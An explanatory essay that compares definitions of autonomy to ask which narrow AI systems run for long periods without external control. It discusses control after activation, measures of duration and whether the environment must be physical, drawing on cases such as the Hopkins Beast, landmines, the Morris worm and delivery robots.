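# Narrow AI that runs for long periods without external control: what qualifies and what can go wrong

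## Where the definition comes from and what narrow AI means

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built or trained for one task or a few related tasks, such as recognising speech or driving a car. In 2005, the roboticist George Bekey defined an autonomous system as one that can work in the real world for extended periods without any form of external control. A narrow AI program can be excellent at its task and still not be autonomous, because it waits for a person before every step. A machine with no AI in it can also run unattended for days.

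Deciding which machines count as "autonomous" was already difficult before most of the technology existed. In the early 1960s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland built a wheeled robot, known as the Hopkins Beast, to roam the laboratory's hallways and keep itself running. Ronald McConnell, who worked on it as a student engineer, described it in letters in 2008. Sonar kept the robot in the middle of the corridor and away from people. A camera scanned the walls for rectangles with the proportions of an electrical outlet's cover plate, and an arm lined with small switches then felt for the plate and tried to plug in. If the prongs did not fit, the robot tried again at the height needed for an upside-down socket. If it found no current, it unplugged and moved on. The robot had no onboard computer, and the engineers set its behaviour by running cables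 between hand-built logic circuits. A charge lasted about three hours, but the longest run lasted 40.6 hours before a simple mechanical failure ended it.

McConnell considered the Beast more or less autonomous, and the case for this is good but has weaknesses. The engineers could send it general commands such as "You are hungry" over a radio link, which they did in tests and demonstrations. The Beast also spent 1,669 of its 1,929 running hours charging, so it was standing still beside a wall for most of the time it operated independently. And when the hallways proved more hazardous than expected, the engineers had to devise escapes from loose cables and cluttered offices, which they added under names like "Panic" and "Rattle-out".

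In *Autonomous Systems*, an article from the same laboratory, Watson and Scheidt (2005) reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that can change their behaviour in response to unanticipated events. The Beast's patched-in escapes count against it under this definition, because someone had anticipated that it would need to get out of an office before it could do so. Watson and Scheidt still call the Beast autonomous. Bekey's definition, published in the same year, has no such condition, so the Beast fits it more easily.

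### Narrow AI, general AI and automation

The speech recognition in Apple's Siri and the recommendation engine of an online shop are both narrow AI. Neither can do the other's task. General AI would be able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can. The usual examples of it, HAL in *2001* and Skynet in *The Terminator*, come from films.

The citation "Heath (2018)" for the terms "narrow AI" and "general AI" most likely refers to an explainer that the journalist Nick Heath wrote for the technology news site ZDNet. The attribution is uncertain because Tor Hacker's *What is AI?* (2018), a blog's copy from September of that year, has no byline, and ZDNET's *What is AI?* is now a different text that mentions ChatGPT. The explainer distinguishes narrow AI, systems that have learned specific tasks without being explicitly programmed to do them, from general AI, an adaptable intellect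 like a person's that can learn jobs as different as cutting hair and building spreadsheets. St. Cloud State University's *What is AI*, a set of extracts from a later version, has nearly the same wording.

The explainer mentions autonomy only in passing, saying that people want robots to act autonomously and that fully autonomous vehicles did not yet exist, and it never defines the word. The wording about autonomy therefore comes only from Bekey, and asking whether narrow AI can be autonomous combines ideas from two separate works.

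Other definitions of narrow AI differ from the explainer's on which systems qualify. *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics* (2024), a primer for public health workers, omits the explainer's requirement that the system has learned. It defines narrow AI as performing a discrete task or a set of closely related ones, without being able to carry its skills outside that domain. It counts autonomous vehicles and large language models as narrow, though the classification of language models is now disputed. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Clinical Pathology* (2025) adds the requirement that the system do its task as well as a human or better. Requiring learning would exclude a controller that runs on hand-written rules, and requiring human-level performance would exclude a mediocre image classifier, yet an owner can leave either system running unattended and either can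 do damage. It is therefore more useful to define narrow AI only by the range of its tasks.

Automation, the third term, means following a fixed procedure with little or no human involvement. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) divides it into a fixed kind, which has a specific rule for every situation, and a flexible kind, which uses different rules in different situations, as when a factory makes several products. Its example of the fixed kind is an aeroplane's autopilot. But the 2018 explainer gives an autopilot as a possible example of an expert system, a type of AI in which programmers write rules that imitate a specialist's decisions. Writers can therefore classify the same device as either automation or AI, and neither label determines whether somebody has to watch it.

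A better test covers the surroundings as well as the machine. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, uses the example of a welding robot that corrects its own movements through feedback. Nobody prescribes its exact motor commands, but it still belongs to classical automation because engineers designed the factory floor along with the robot and dealt with most of the likely variations in advance. An autonomous robot has to work in places that nobody has arranged for it, so it must make decisions that nobody specified. The textbook puts self-driving cars, drones and humanoid robots in a middle ground between rigid factory automation and fully general artificial agents. Most of the hard cases for narrow AI are in this middle ground.

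### Bekey's three clauses

Bekey, who died in 2024, was a professor at the University of Southern California. His book *Autonomous Robots* (MIT Press, 2005) surveys the field. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book covers more than 300 systems, including autonomous helicopters and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and living systems can be considered the prototypes of autonomous ones. This comparison probably explains a good deal about the definition, since an animal has to cope with whatever it meets, without anyone steering it, for as long as it lives.

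Bekey's account of autonomy builds on his definition of a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) quote the passage from his book in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office. A robot needs sensors to gather information from its environment, "processing ability that emulates some aspects of cognition", and actuators, which exert force on the world to move the robot or one of its limbs. Bekey allowed that purely reactive behaviour, like the stretch reflex in a human leg, takes no deep cognitive ability, but held that a robot needs on-board intelligence to perform significant tasks autonomously. Lin and colleagues use the definition to explain why some everyday machines are not robots. A coffee machine does not think, and a personal computer depends on human input and by itself hardly senses or affects the world outside it.

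The same report gives Bekey's definition of autonomy as the capacity to operate "in the real-world environment", "without any form of external ..." and "for extended periods of time". The first condition excludes programs that only ever act inside a simulation. The second is the strictest, and if "any form" includes the programmer who wrote the software, no machine could satisfy it. Lin and colleagues addressed this problem in 2008 by refining the wording so that only control after activation counts and a machine may be autonomous in only some areas of operation. The third condition has no stated minimum, so the Beast's 40.6 hours may or may not satisfy it.

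The word "capacity" in the definition means that autonomy depends on what a system can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. A car that can drive itself across a city still has that capacity when a safety driver sits behind the wheel, although the risk of the trip may change a great deal.

The definition also does not require the system to learn, be intelligent, or even succeed at anything. A machine that wandered about uselessly for a month would satisfy all three clauses. The account of a robot adds that a robot must think, at least in a minimal sense, but it does not require a goal.

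### How later definitions compare

Later definitions add goals. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) describes autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while "operating independently of external control". This keeps Bekey's clause on control almost word for word and drops the other two, perhaps because a spacecraft's designers can take a hostile environment and a long mission for granted. NASA also distinguishes autonomy from AI, which it may use, and from automation, which it often relies on. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), a University of Toronto thesis on spacecraft control, quotes these distinctions in full. The Beast fits them well, since it had some autonomy, a great deal of automation, and no AI in the explainer's sense of a system that has learned its task.

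Maranto reads the definition as requiring a system to direct itself towards its goals and to be self-sufficient enough to operate independently. A system can meet one requirement much better than the other. The Beast was highly self-sufficient because it found its own power, but it had little self-direction, since finding power was nearly all it did. A self-driving car that needs a depot worker to plug it in has the opposite profile.

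Gammelli and colleagues define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and pursue objectives without "direct external guidance", particularly from human operators. This definition again omits duration but keeps the reference to the robot's surroundings. It is much less strict about control than Bekey's, which rules out "any form of external control". A person who sets a destination, or approves a route from a distant office, arguably gives no *direct* guidance but might well be exercising some form of external control.

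The engineering suggests why they would soften it. Their version of Bekey's sense-think-act account is a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each action changes what the robot sees next. In a real robot, the parts of this loop run at different speeds. In their example of a four-rotor drone, software looks for objects in about 30 camera frames a second and revises its map about twice a second. A planner produces new trajectories about ten times a second, and a flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second. A person could easily choose where the drone goes or order it to land, but no person could take over the flight controller's work. Whether a drone is free of external control therefore depends on which part of the loop the definition is about, and Bekey's wording does not specify one.

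Duration still appears in the literature. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes autonomous systems as having to, without external intervention, operate for extended periods under significant uncertainty about their environment and compensate for some failure in their own parts. This is close to Bekey's three clauses, with compensating for failure added as a fourth. The Beast did badly on the fourth, since a simple mechanical fault ended its best run.

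| Definition | Surroundings | Control | Duration | What it adds to Bekey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekey (2005), as Lin and colleagues report it | The real world | No external control of any form | Extended periods | – |
| NASA | Not mentioned | Independent of external control | Not mentioned | Achieves goals |
| Gammelli and colleagues | An environment that the robot perceives | No direct external guidance | Not mentioned | Pursues objectives |
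| *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* | Dynamic and uncertain | Independent of external human input | Not mentioned | Achieves a given goal within set rules |
| *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* | Significantly uncertain | No external intervention | Extended periods | Compensates for some failures |
| Watson and Scheidt | An open physical world | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Adapts to unanticipated events |

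Nearly every definition of autonomy includes a condition about external control, though its strength varies, and most leave out duration. The omission matters little to an engineer who wants to know how to build a robot, but it matters more to anyone concerned with harm. A car that parks itself in thirty seconds while its owner watches is autonomous by NASA's definition and doubtfully so by Bekey's, and the owner will notice at once if it hits something. When a machine runs unattended for weeks, parts wear out, the surroundings change, and a small error can repeat many times before anyone sees it.

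Bekey's version is therefore more useful for thinking about narrow AI that people leave to run alone, though its terms are loose. It raises the questions of which narrow systems, if any, meet all three clauses and what risks follow when they do.

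## What counts as external control

People outside a machine always influence what it does, so Bekey's requirement that it operate without "any form of external control" is hard to apply. Lin and colleagues explain why they loosened it in an appendix to their 2008 report. The looser definition handles ordinary cases well but also includes some surprising ones.

### The programmer problem

The appendix starts with two machines that seem clearly not autonomous: one that a person steers entirely from a distance, and a laptop, which needs someone to give it inputs. But a robot is more or less a computer that senses and moves, and it too runs a program. The people who wrote that program decided in advance how the robot would respond to its surroundings. If their influence counts as external control, the robot is no more autonomous than a toy car controlled through a cable. The same is true if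 another program wrote the robot's software, because a person was still involved at some earlier step.

Lin and colleagues compare this reasoning with the argument that nobody acts freely because every human action has earlier causes outside the person. Without trying to refute either argument, they stipulate that artificial autonomy is possible, and that a machine can have it even if its design fully determines what it will do in given conditions. To allow this, they leave programmers and designers out of the causal chain. Ordinary speech gives them some support, since most people would call a character in a virtual world at least partly autonomous if it wandered about by itself, even though somebody wrote its code.

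The 2008 definition follows from this. It keeps Bekey's three clauses but applies them only "once the machine is activated and at least in some areas of operation". It does not state the exemption for programmers, but the phrase about activation largely provides it, since programmers have usually finished before anyone switches the machine on. Lin and colleagues set aside questions of moral responsibility when they define autonomy, so a programmer whose influence does not count as control may still be to blame for what the machine does.

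### What each change lets in

Some version of the exemption for programmers seems unavoidable, but not everyone accepts it. *Regulating autonomous weapons*, an article on the Australian defence-policy site The Strategist, reserves "fully autonomous" for a weapon that can define, select and engage its targets with no external control, and it counts the people who write the targeting criteria as controllers. The Patriot anti-missile system can select targets by itself, but programmers define its criteria and a person has to press a "Confirm" button before it engages, so the article rates it one-third autonomous. This definition is useful for arguing about who decided what a weapon may attack. It is less useful for predicting what a machine will do unattended, because the criteria work the same way whether or not the programmer counts as a controller.

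The exemption has a drawback, because it covers a designer who scripts a machine's every movement as well as one who gives it a broad goal. The V-1 flying bomb of the Second World War is an extreme case. Hew (2006) explains in *The Generation of Situational Awareness within Autonomous Systems* that the launch ramp set the bomb's direction, a pendulum and a gyroscopic compass held it, and the turns of a small propeller measured the range. Nobody could redirect the bomb after launch, so in the 2008 sense it was free of external control from the moment it left the ramp. The only reason not to call it autonomous is that its flight was short.

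Under the wording about activation, starting the system does not make someone its controller. The US Department of Defense uses the same idea in its directive on autonomous weapons, which covers systems that "once activated" select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The philosopher Michael Wheeler quotes the directive in his handbook chapter *Autonomy*.

Activation is harder to define for a machine that never switches off. Suppose a delivery robot stays on for a year and a dispatcher sends it a new address each morning. Whether the address counts as external control or as a new activation, the robot runs without external control for at most a day at a time. But the phrase "some areas of operation" allows the robot to count as autonomous for the whole year in finding its way, even though people chose its destinations.

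That phrase is meant to cover machines that people control only in part. Lin and colleagues, for example, count the Air Force's Predator drone as a robot with some autonomy because it makes some navigational decisions itself, although people mostly steer it remotely. In a later article, *The Blind Spot in Robot-Enabled Warfare*, Hew lists the same drone at "zero autonomy". The two classifications are compatible if one is about navigation and the other about firing missiles, but either alone would mislead a reader about the aircraft.

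Taken literally, the words "at least in some areas" cover almost any machine that performs one function by itself, including a car that parks itself but needs a driver for everything else. Calling a machine autonomous therefore conveys very little unless the speaker names the function. An "area" could also mean a place, as when a vehicle drives itself only in one district. The Predator example suggests that Lin and colleagues meant functions, but the wording allows both readings.

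### The landmine

Hew, a scientist at Australia's defence research organisation, measures autonomy by how long a system runs before it refers back to a human for input, which avoids the question of who counts as a controller. A word processor that asks for confirmation at each replacement runs for less than five seconds. The Mars rovers average more than 20 minutes, because radio signals take time to reach Earth and return. The word processor's "Replace All" command never refers back, so its autonomy is infinite. A landmine's autonomy is also infinite, because it explodes under whoever treads on it without input from the soldier who laid it.

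Lin and colleagues reject this result in an appendix footnote, citing a 2007 article in which Hew used the same measure. They accept that the measure may be useful in some technical discussions but think it is irrelevant to ethics and risk, which they believe arise from a system's ability to make choices that nobody predicted or wanted. They add that it seems incoherent to call unthinking objects such as landmines or toasters autonomous.

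The argument about risk is weak. A few paragraphs later, the same appendix stipulates that autonomy does not imply unpredictability, so by their own account a machine can be autonomous without posing the kind of risk they describe. Landmines don't fit their picture of where risk comes from either. A mine is dangerous because it makes no real choices. It explodes under soldiers and farmers alike, and the person who laid it cannot know who will set it off, or in what year.

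Their point about unthinking objects is more intuitively convincing, but the 2008 definition of autonomy does not mention thinking. An armed landmine meets every clause of that definition because it operates in the real world, nobody controls it once it is armed, and it can wait for years. The thinking requirement comes from the report's separate definition of a robot, which has to think "in a deliberative, non-mechanical sense". That has to involve more than processing information, or most electronic devices would qualify. Lin and colleagues explain it as some degree of autonomy, or decision-making that external controllers do not influence, which gives the machine an appearance of deliberation.

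The explanation is circular. The mine lacks autonomy because it does not think, and it does not think because it lacks autonomy. Requiring only an "appearance" of deliberation does not solve the problem, since how deliberate a machine looks depends on who is watching and how well they understand it. One of the report's examples suggests that the requirement to think excludes little. Lin and colleagues imagine a small sensor that drifts on wind or water and releases a payload when a heat switch trips. They concede that it appears to sense, think and act, but they do not count it as a robot because it has no power source of its own.

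Elsewhere, the report offers a more usable test. Lin and colleagues allow that a future "smart" mine could count as a robot if it could discriminate among targets and act on its surroundings in some way other than exploding. An engineer could check both conditions. The Captor sea mine, which Hew's later article lists, arguably meets them already because it listens for targets and carries a torpedo. But discrimination comes in degrees, since even a pressure plate distinguishes a footstep from a falling leaf.

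Goodrich and colleagues use a toaster to distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated toaster heats every kind of bread for the same time, whereas an autonomous one would sense how brown the toast was. The two differ by a single sensor. If responding to one measurement is enough for autonomy, a landmine is also autonomous, because it detonates in response to one measurement.

In *The Blind Spot in Robot-Enabled Warfare*, Hew argues that every robot that people program belongs in the same category as a mine. Some writers object that a trigger sets off a mine, whereas a robot decides. Hew replies that this distinction matters only for a machine that could supervise itself by inspecting and rewriting its own programs, and he knew of no working example at the time. He takes Lin and colleagues to be objecting that a mine's mechanism is too crude, and replies that this confuses how a device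 works with how well it works.

His best evidence is the roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan. A bomb has low autonomy if the person who laid it waits and detonates it by remote control, and high autonomy if the victim sets it off. The explosive and the injuries may be identical in both cases, but the person who laid the bomb can leave only if the victim will trigger it.

Hew's measure gives "Replace All" and the landmine the same score, so it cannot be used to judge how worried to be about a system. He therefore adds two quantities, the amount of information a system uses about its surroundings and the severity of the consequences if it errs. The mine uses one bit, pressed or not pressed, while the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, which a captain can release to fire without further approval, uses megabytes of radar tracks. Hew also imagines a rifle that a person fires by remote control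 on hearing shots through an acoustic sensor. If engineers remove the person and wire the sensor to the rifle, the result is functionally equivalent to a landmine, though more aware. For Hew, the practical question is whether a system is aware enough to go without human input for a given time in a given situation.

A second fault is that the 2006 measure counts only how often the system requests instructions, not how often people intervene unasked. A drone that never requests instructions would score as infinitely autonomous even if a pilot watched it constantly and corrected it every minute. The later article fixes this by measuring the interval between the operators' acts of supervision, whoever starts them.

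Hew seems to be right about control. Nobody controls an armed mine, and a definition based on external control should reflect that. Lin and colleagues wanted to exclude a device with practically no intelligence, but the term "AI" already excludes it, so "autonomous" doesn't have to. A landmine runs without external control for extended periods, but it is not narrow AI.

### The worm

Software is a harder case than the mine because it has no body. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help, and an early one began spreading across the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes system administrators across the United States arriving at work the next day to find their computers heavily overloaded. New processes appeared faster than anyone could kill them, and restarting a machine helped for only a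 few minutes.

According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), Robert Morris, a new student at Cornell University, set out to write a program that would spread slowly and secretly, and he released it through a machine at MIT to hide that he was responsible. When he saw how quickly it was multiplying, he and a friend sent out instructions for dismantling it. The security company Exabeam reports that the network was too congested for the message to get through.

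The worm meets the 2008 definition's condition on control more convincingly than most robots do. Morris's programming does not count as external control, and his release of the worm was its activation. Nobody directed it afterwards, and Morris tried to stop it and failed. It had none of the wheels or arms that Bekey required of a robot, but it overloaded real computers, so it was not operating only in a simulation. It was also more versatile than a mine, because how it got into a computer depended on what it found there. *A Tour of the Worm* describes several of its methods, including exploiting weaknesses in common network programs and guessing passwords. Still, it was a conventional program and need not be called AI.

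The mine and the worm became uncontrolled in different ways. A soldier who lays a mine gives up control on purpose, and the mine then does roughly what its designer intended. Morris lost control of a program that was already doing something he had not intended. The 2008 definition does not distinguish between these cases, because it depends on whether external control is present and not on whether anyone wanted it to be absent.

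The worm also complicates the question of whose control matters. Each administrator could have ended the worm's activity on a local computer by disconnecting it, but none of them could do anything about the worm as a whole. Legal scholars at the University of Queensland describe autonomy as a relation, meaning that a thing is autonomous only from someone or something else. In this sense, the worm was autonomous from Morris throughout, but on any one computer it was autonomous from the administrator only until the administrator disconnected that computer.

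### Control after activation

Once programmers are set aside, the disagreements are about what people do while a machine is running. Bekey's clause can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a machine is under external control if any person could change its behaviour after activation, whether or not anyone does. This takes "any form" literally. On the loose reading, a machine is under external control only if it cannot carry on without a person directing or approving its actions. This gives more weight to the word "capacity" in the definition, and it agrees with the Queensland scholars' basic description of technological autonomy as performing a task without requiring real-time interaction with an operator.

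| Form of control | What people do | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steer the machine directly from a distance | Defeats autonomy | Defeats it for the functions they steer |
| Remote assistance | Give advice or permission; the machine still acts | Defeats autonomy | Defeats it only where the machine must wait for an answer |
| Supervision | Watch, with the power to stop or correct | Defeats autonomy | Leaves it intact |
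| Stop button that nobody is watching | Nothing, though someone could press it | Defeats autonomy | Leaves it intact |
| Software updates | Change the program between or during runs | Defeat autonomy | Leave it intact between updates |
| Geographic limits | Decide where the machine may go | Defeat it only if people can move the limits during a run | Leave it intact |

Teleoperation is clearly external control when a person does all the controlling, but often the machine does some of it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes "shared autonomy" as an alternative to choosing between manual control and full automation. The amount of help a robot gives varies with the task, the context and the user's abilities. A person and a machine may then both contribute to one movement of an arm, and it would be hard to say which of them controlled it.

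People disagree most about remote assistance. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) imagine a program that buys shares in the best company available, using criteria its designers have fully coded. When two companies tie, one version of the program messages its user and buys shares in whichever company the user picks. Another version breaks the tie itself, perhaps alphabetically or at random. Johnson and Verdicchio call the first version less autonomous, which seems right, but on most days the two versions would do the same thing. A single question to the user disqualifies the first version on the strict reading, while on the loose reading that version lacks autonomy only in breaking ties.

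Wheeler thinks a vehicle "simply isn't autonomous, in any reasonable sense" to the extent that it has to seek input from a human, on board or remote, before it categorises what it sees or acts on it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead treats a robot that requests help when its uncertainty passes a threshold as exercising a normal, bounded kind of autonomy. The two views are closer than they seem, because Wheeler's "to the extent that" makes autonomy a matter of degree. A car that needs permission for every lane change has hardly any autonomy, while one that requests help with one blocked road in a thousand trips has given up very little. Much also depends on whether the car can manage without an answer, for example by pulling over or finding another route rather than stopping in the road.

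A person supervising a machine may watch it without ever intervening. On a strict reading, the supervisor's power to correct the machine is enough to count as external control. On a looser reading, the machine still runs without external control if it would keep going after the supervisor left, as many machines would. Whether supervisors notice trouble in time is a separate question from whether their presence makes the machine less autonomous.

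The strict reading's main defect is that it counts a stop button as external control even when nobody is there to press it. If two identical machines run overnight in locked, unattended buildings and only one has a stop button, the strict reading counts only the other as autonomous, although both will do the same things until morning and any failure will be equally bad in both. Morris in effect had a stop button, because he knew how to dismantle the worm, but he had no way of getting the instructions to anyone in time.

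The eighth Hague Convention, of 1907, treats control more sensibly. As Hew notes, it forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Nobody steers a drifting mine, so "control" must mean something like staying near enough to deal with it. The drafters assumed that this control ends when people leave, and they required a mechanism in the mine to make it harmless after that.

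It is unclear whether software updates count as external control under the 2008 definition, which exempts programmers' influence but counts influence after activation. Hew's later article describes robots as machines that operators program intermittently, and he counts each round of programming as an act of supervision. On that view, an update ends one period of autonomous operation and begins another. A machine updated every month would then be autonomous for a month at a time, while a worm that nobody could update would have no such limit. This works well enough for occasional updates, but updates sent during a job to change its outcome are closer to slow teleoperation.

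Geographic limits are the weakest form of control in the list. A boundary that engineers fix before the machine starts is part of its design and falls under the exemption for programmers, but one that someone can redraw while the machine is moving is external control on the strict reading. In both cases, the boundary doesn't determine what the machine does inside it. Johnson and Verdicchio make a similar point about the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Its owner can predict that it will not climb the walls, because it lacks the parts, but cannot predict its path across the floor.

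Wheeler's account of control explains why a boundary differs from steering. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he observes that being in control of something does not require controlling every force that acts on it. A footballer taking a free kick does not control the wind, and a skilled one may even use it to score. Similarly, a red light changes what a self-driving car does without taking over the driving, because the car's own software detects the light and applies the brakes. This kind of influence works through the machine's own selection of actions, whereas teleoperation replaces that selection.

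The loose reading is the better starting point for judging risk because it identifies machines that can keep acting after everyone has left. It doesn't establish whether everyone has left, so an assessor also needs to know who, if anyone, could change the particular function quickly enough to matter. The strict reading counts both a supervisor with a working brake and an office worker with a password in a drawer as controllers, though they offer very different protection.

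### Whether "autonomous" is the right word

Johnson and Verdicchio would rather drop much of this vocabulary. They argue that AI researchers use "autonomy" as a metaphor for several kinds of computation, while the public understands it in the human sense, as having interests of one's own and choosing freely. People then fear that machines will escape control to pursue their own interests.

According to Johnson and Verdicchio, the researchers mean something more modest. They call an artefact autonomous when its course of action takes shape while it runs, without human intervention and in response to conditions around it. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also needs no intervention, but it does not qualify because the programmer fixes its whole course when writing it. The V-1 does not qualify either, which fixes one weakness of the 2008 definition. The landmine probably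 still qualifies, but only just, because it can do only one thing and Johnson and Verdicchio also count a wider scope of action as greater autonomy.

They add that every AI system includes people. Someone decides to launch a military drone, gives it its first inputs, monitors it and recalls it, and institutions make its strikes count as acts of war. They call ignoring these people "sociotechnical blindness". On this view, the drone itself can be autonomous, but the larger system of drone, crew and command never runs without people.

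This is a useful corrective to talk of machines that choose their own ends. But Johnson and Verdicchio also conclude that public fear is misdirected, because designers control how artefacts behave by specifying the range of possible outputs in the program and the hardware. This conflicts with their own analysis of unpredictability. They observe that people pay little attention to an artefact that needs no help, and therefore do not know what inputs it has received or what it will do next. Setting the range of what a machine can do is a much weaker form of control than deciding what it does. Morris, for example, wrote every instruction in his worm but misjudged how fast it would spread.

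Roff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticizes writers for conflating automation, autonomy and AI. A minimal definition of autonomy is the ability to act without an operator's intervention, but automated systems can do this too, so the definition doesn't clearly distinguish the two. Fuller definitions require a system to compose and select among courses of action, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. These definitions separate a self-driving car from a conveyor belt, but they rely on the concept of intelligence, which psychologists and engineers have never precisely defined.

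Lin and colleagues face the same choice over whether their definition should require thought. Requiring it makes the definition depend on a word they cannot explain independently, but dropping it means the definition covers landmines and a good deal of plain automation. The minimal version is safer for studying harm because everything it includes can run with nobody in charge, even though it includes more than most people would call autonomous.

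Wheeler offers the most developed alternative. He understands autonomy as self-governance, which for a machine means control over its own behaviour. Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, he assesses this control by how far the machine's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct it, how far those mechanisms arose within the machine instead of coming from an outside designer, and how far it can reflect on them and change them. A landmine scores zero on all three, so Wheeler can exclude it without the circular appeal to thought.

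These qualities are all internal to the machine, so they don't show whether anyone outside is controlling it. A learning robot under constant human watch could score well on them, while a crude controller running alone in a pumping station would score close to zero and could still flood a town. Wheeler recognises that present systems lack this demanding kind of autonomy. He describes a milder kind, in which people cede a significant degree of control to a machine within its domain of operation, and he places self-driving cars and autonomous weapons there. This milder kind is close to the 2008 definition, but Wheeler describes it from the perspective of the people who hand over control.

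*Physical AI* defines a robot's autonomy solely as the degree to which people have delegated the selection and adjustment of actions to it, within limits they specify. It flatly rejects the view that autonomy is the absence of human control. A robot may plan its own route and still need authorisation for a dangerous manipulation. The survey also separates autonomy from intelligence, since a narrow machine may run with little intervention and a very capable one may work under close supervision.

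The Shanghai usage probably describes how companies deploy robots more accurately than Bekey's definition, but it doesn't imply, as Bekey's does, that nobody outside is in charge. Under the Shanghai usage, a warehouse robot with an attentive supervisor and the same robot in an empty warehouse are equally autonomous because their owner has delegated the same decisions to both, even though only the second is operating without external control.

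## How long, in what surroundings and to what degree

Bekey set no minimum for "extended periods of time", and later writers have not supplied one. The University of Colorado Boulder's *What is an Autonomous System?* requires "increasingly extended periods of time", a standard that rises as machines improve. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, assumes that an autonomous system can repeat its function over "a significant time horizon" and also gives no figure. Any figure would be hard to defend, since an hour is a long time for a program that trades shares but almost nothing for a space probe.

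### Four yardsticks for duration

Clock time, the length of a run from start to stop, is the simplest measure and is easy to record, but it counts idle time the same as active time. The Hopkins Beast spent most of its running hours charging beside a wall, and a parked car with its computer switched on would log an even longer run without driving anywhere.

Time between interventions measures how long people can leave a machine alone. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study, explains robot autonomy partly as the length of time a worker can neglect the robot. A teleoperated robot needs someone throughout the task, while a delivery robot takes orders at intervals and works without oversight between them. Hew also measures autonomy this way. The weakness of such measures is that the interval depends on how readily a machine requests help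 as well as on how much help it needs. A company could double the interval by making its delivery robots tolerate more doubt before asking for help, without making them any better at crossing roads.

Another option is to count the distance the machine covers or the decisions it makes between interventions. The last measure divides the time between interventions by the time the surroundings usually take to change so much that the machine's current plan no longer works. The result is roughly the number of times the machine had to revise its plan on its own.

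Two invented machines show how much the choice matters. A driverless metro train runs 18 hours a day on a closed track, averages 30 kilometres an hour and stops at a station every two minutes. Control-room staff intervene once a day. A delivery robot works ten-hour shifts on city pavements at 4.5 kilometres an hour and requests help every 40 minutes. Suppose the train makes one decision at each station, whether to hold the doors for late passengers, while the robot decides every two seconds whether to pass, wait or go round. Suppose too that something disrupts the train's timetable about once an hour, and that people, dogs and bicycles disrupt the robot's planned path about every four seconds.

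| Yardstick | Metro train | Delivery robot | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time in one run | 18 hours | 10 hours | Train |
| Time between interventions | 18 hours | 40 minutes | Train, by 27 times |
| Distance per intervention | 540 km | 3 km | Train, by 180 times |
| Decisions per intervention | 540 | 1,200 | Robot, by about 2 times |
| Changes in surroundings per intervention | 18 | 600 | Robot, by about 33 times |

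The train leads the robot on distance but not on decisions, because it travels far while making few of them. The count of decisions also depends more on definition than any other figure in the table. If small corrections to motor speed count as decisions, and each machine makes ten a second, the train makes 648,000 between interventions and the robot 24,000, which puts the train ahead again. It was similarly hard to say what counts as control for Gammelli and colleagues' drone.

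Judging a period by how much the surroundings change during it seems closest to what Bekey wanted. He took living things as the prototypes of autonomous systems, and nobody would call a mayfly less autonomous than a tortoise because its life is shorter. By this measure, the robot's 40 minutes are a fairly extended period. But somebody has to decide which changes count, and even decades of operation in very still surroundings would hardly count as extended. The machine's parts would still wear out, at a rate that has little to do with how fast the surroundings change. An owner deciding whether to leave a machine alone therefore needs to know at least the time between interventions and the pace of the surroundings, and should also keep track of the machine's age.

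### Whether the real world has to be physical

Bekey was writing about robots, so by "the real-world environment" he probably meant physical surroundings. On that reading, a program that trades shares or defends a computer network would not count as autonomous, however long it ran.

Engineers with more general definitions of autonomy tend not to make this distinction. Antsaklis imagines a boundary around a system and treats everything outside it as the environment. The system affects the environment through its outputs, and the environment disturbs the system in return. He applies his definition to a team that works without its general manager and to a bacterium that moves towards light, and it would fit a market just as easily.

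Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization*, represents a system's surroundings as a map, a set of points with links between them. The points are floors for a lift and squares for a chess game. The links can be physical or logical, and driverless cars need both kinds. One map records where the cars and obstacles are on the road, while others record which cars are travelling as a convoy or can exchange messages. Even a physical machine therefore works partly in surroundings that have no location. Sifakis leans towards the physical elsewhere, because he introduces the objects that agents act on as physical systems, though he later calls them simply dynamic systems.

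Whether a system has a body is a poor guide to how demanding its surroundings are. A chess robot may have a camera, an arm and wooden pieces, but it faces only 64 squares and rules that never change. A trading program has no body, yet it competes with rivals who change their strategies, and it can lose real money. If its owner tests the same program on last year's prices, a bad day loses no money and the owner can rerun it. In the live market, the program's own orders move prices, and the owner can't rerun the day.

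This suggests testing whether the people who built or run the system control its surroundings and can reset them, rather than whether those surroundings are physical. They can reset a simulation, which explains why Bekey would exclude one, but they cannot reset a live market, the public internet or a city street. The wider reading also includes a lot of ordinary software, such as a spam filter that runs on a mail server for months. That seems acceptable, because the filter deletes real messages and the people who lose them may never find out.

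Including markets and networks also affects what "extended" means. Prices in a live market can change in a fraction of a second, so a program that trades alone for 40 minutes may encounter far more changes in its surroundings than the delivery robot does in a week.

### Scales that replace a yes-or-no test

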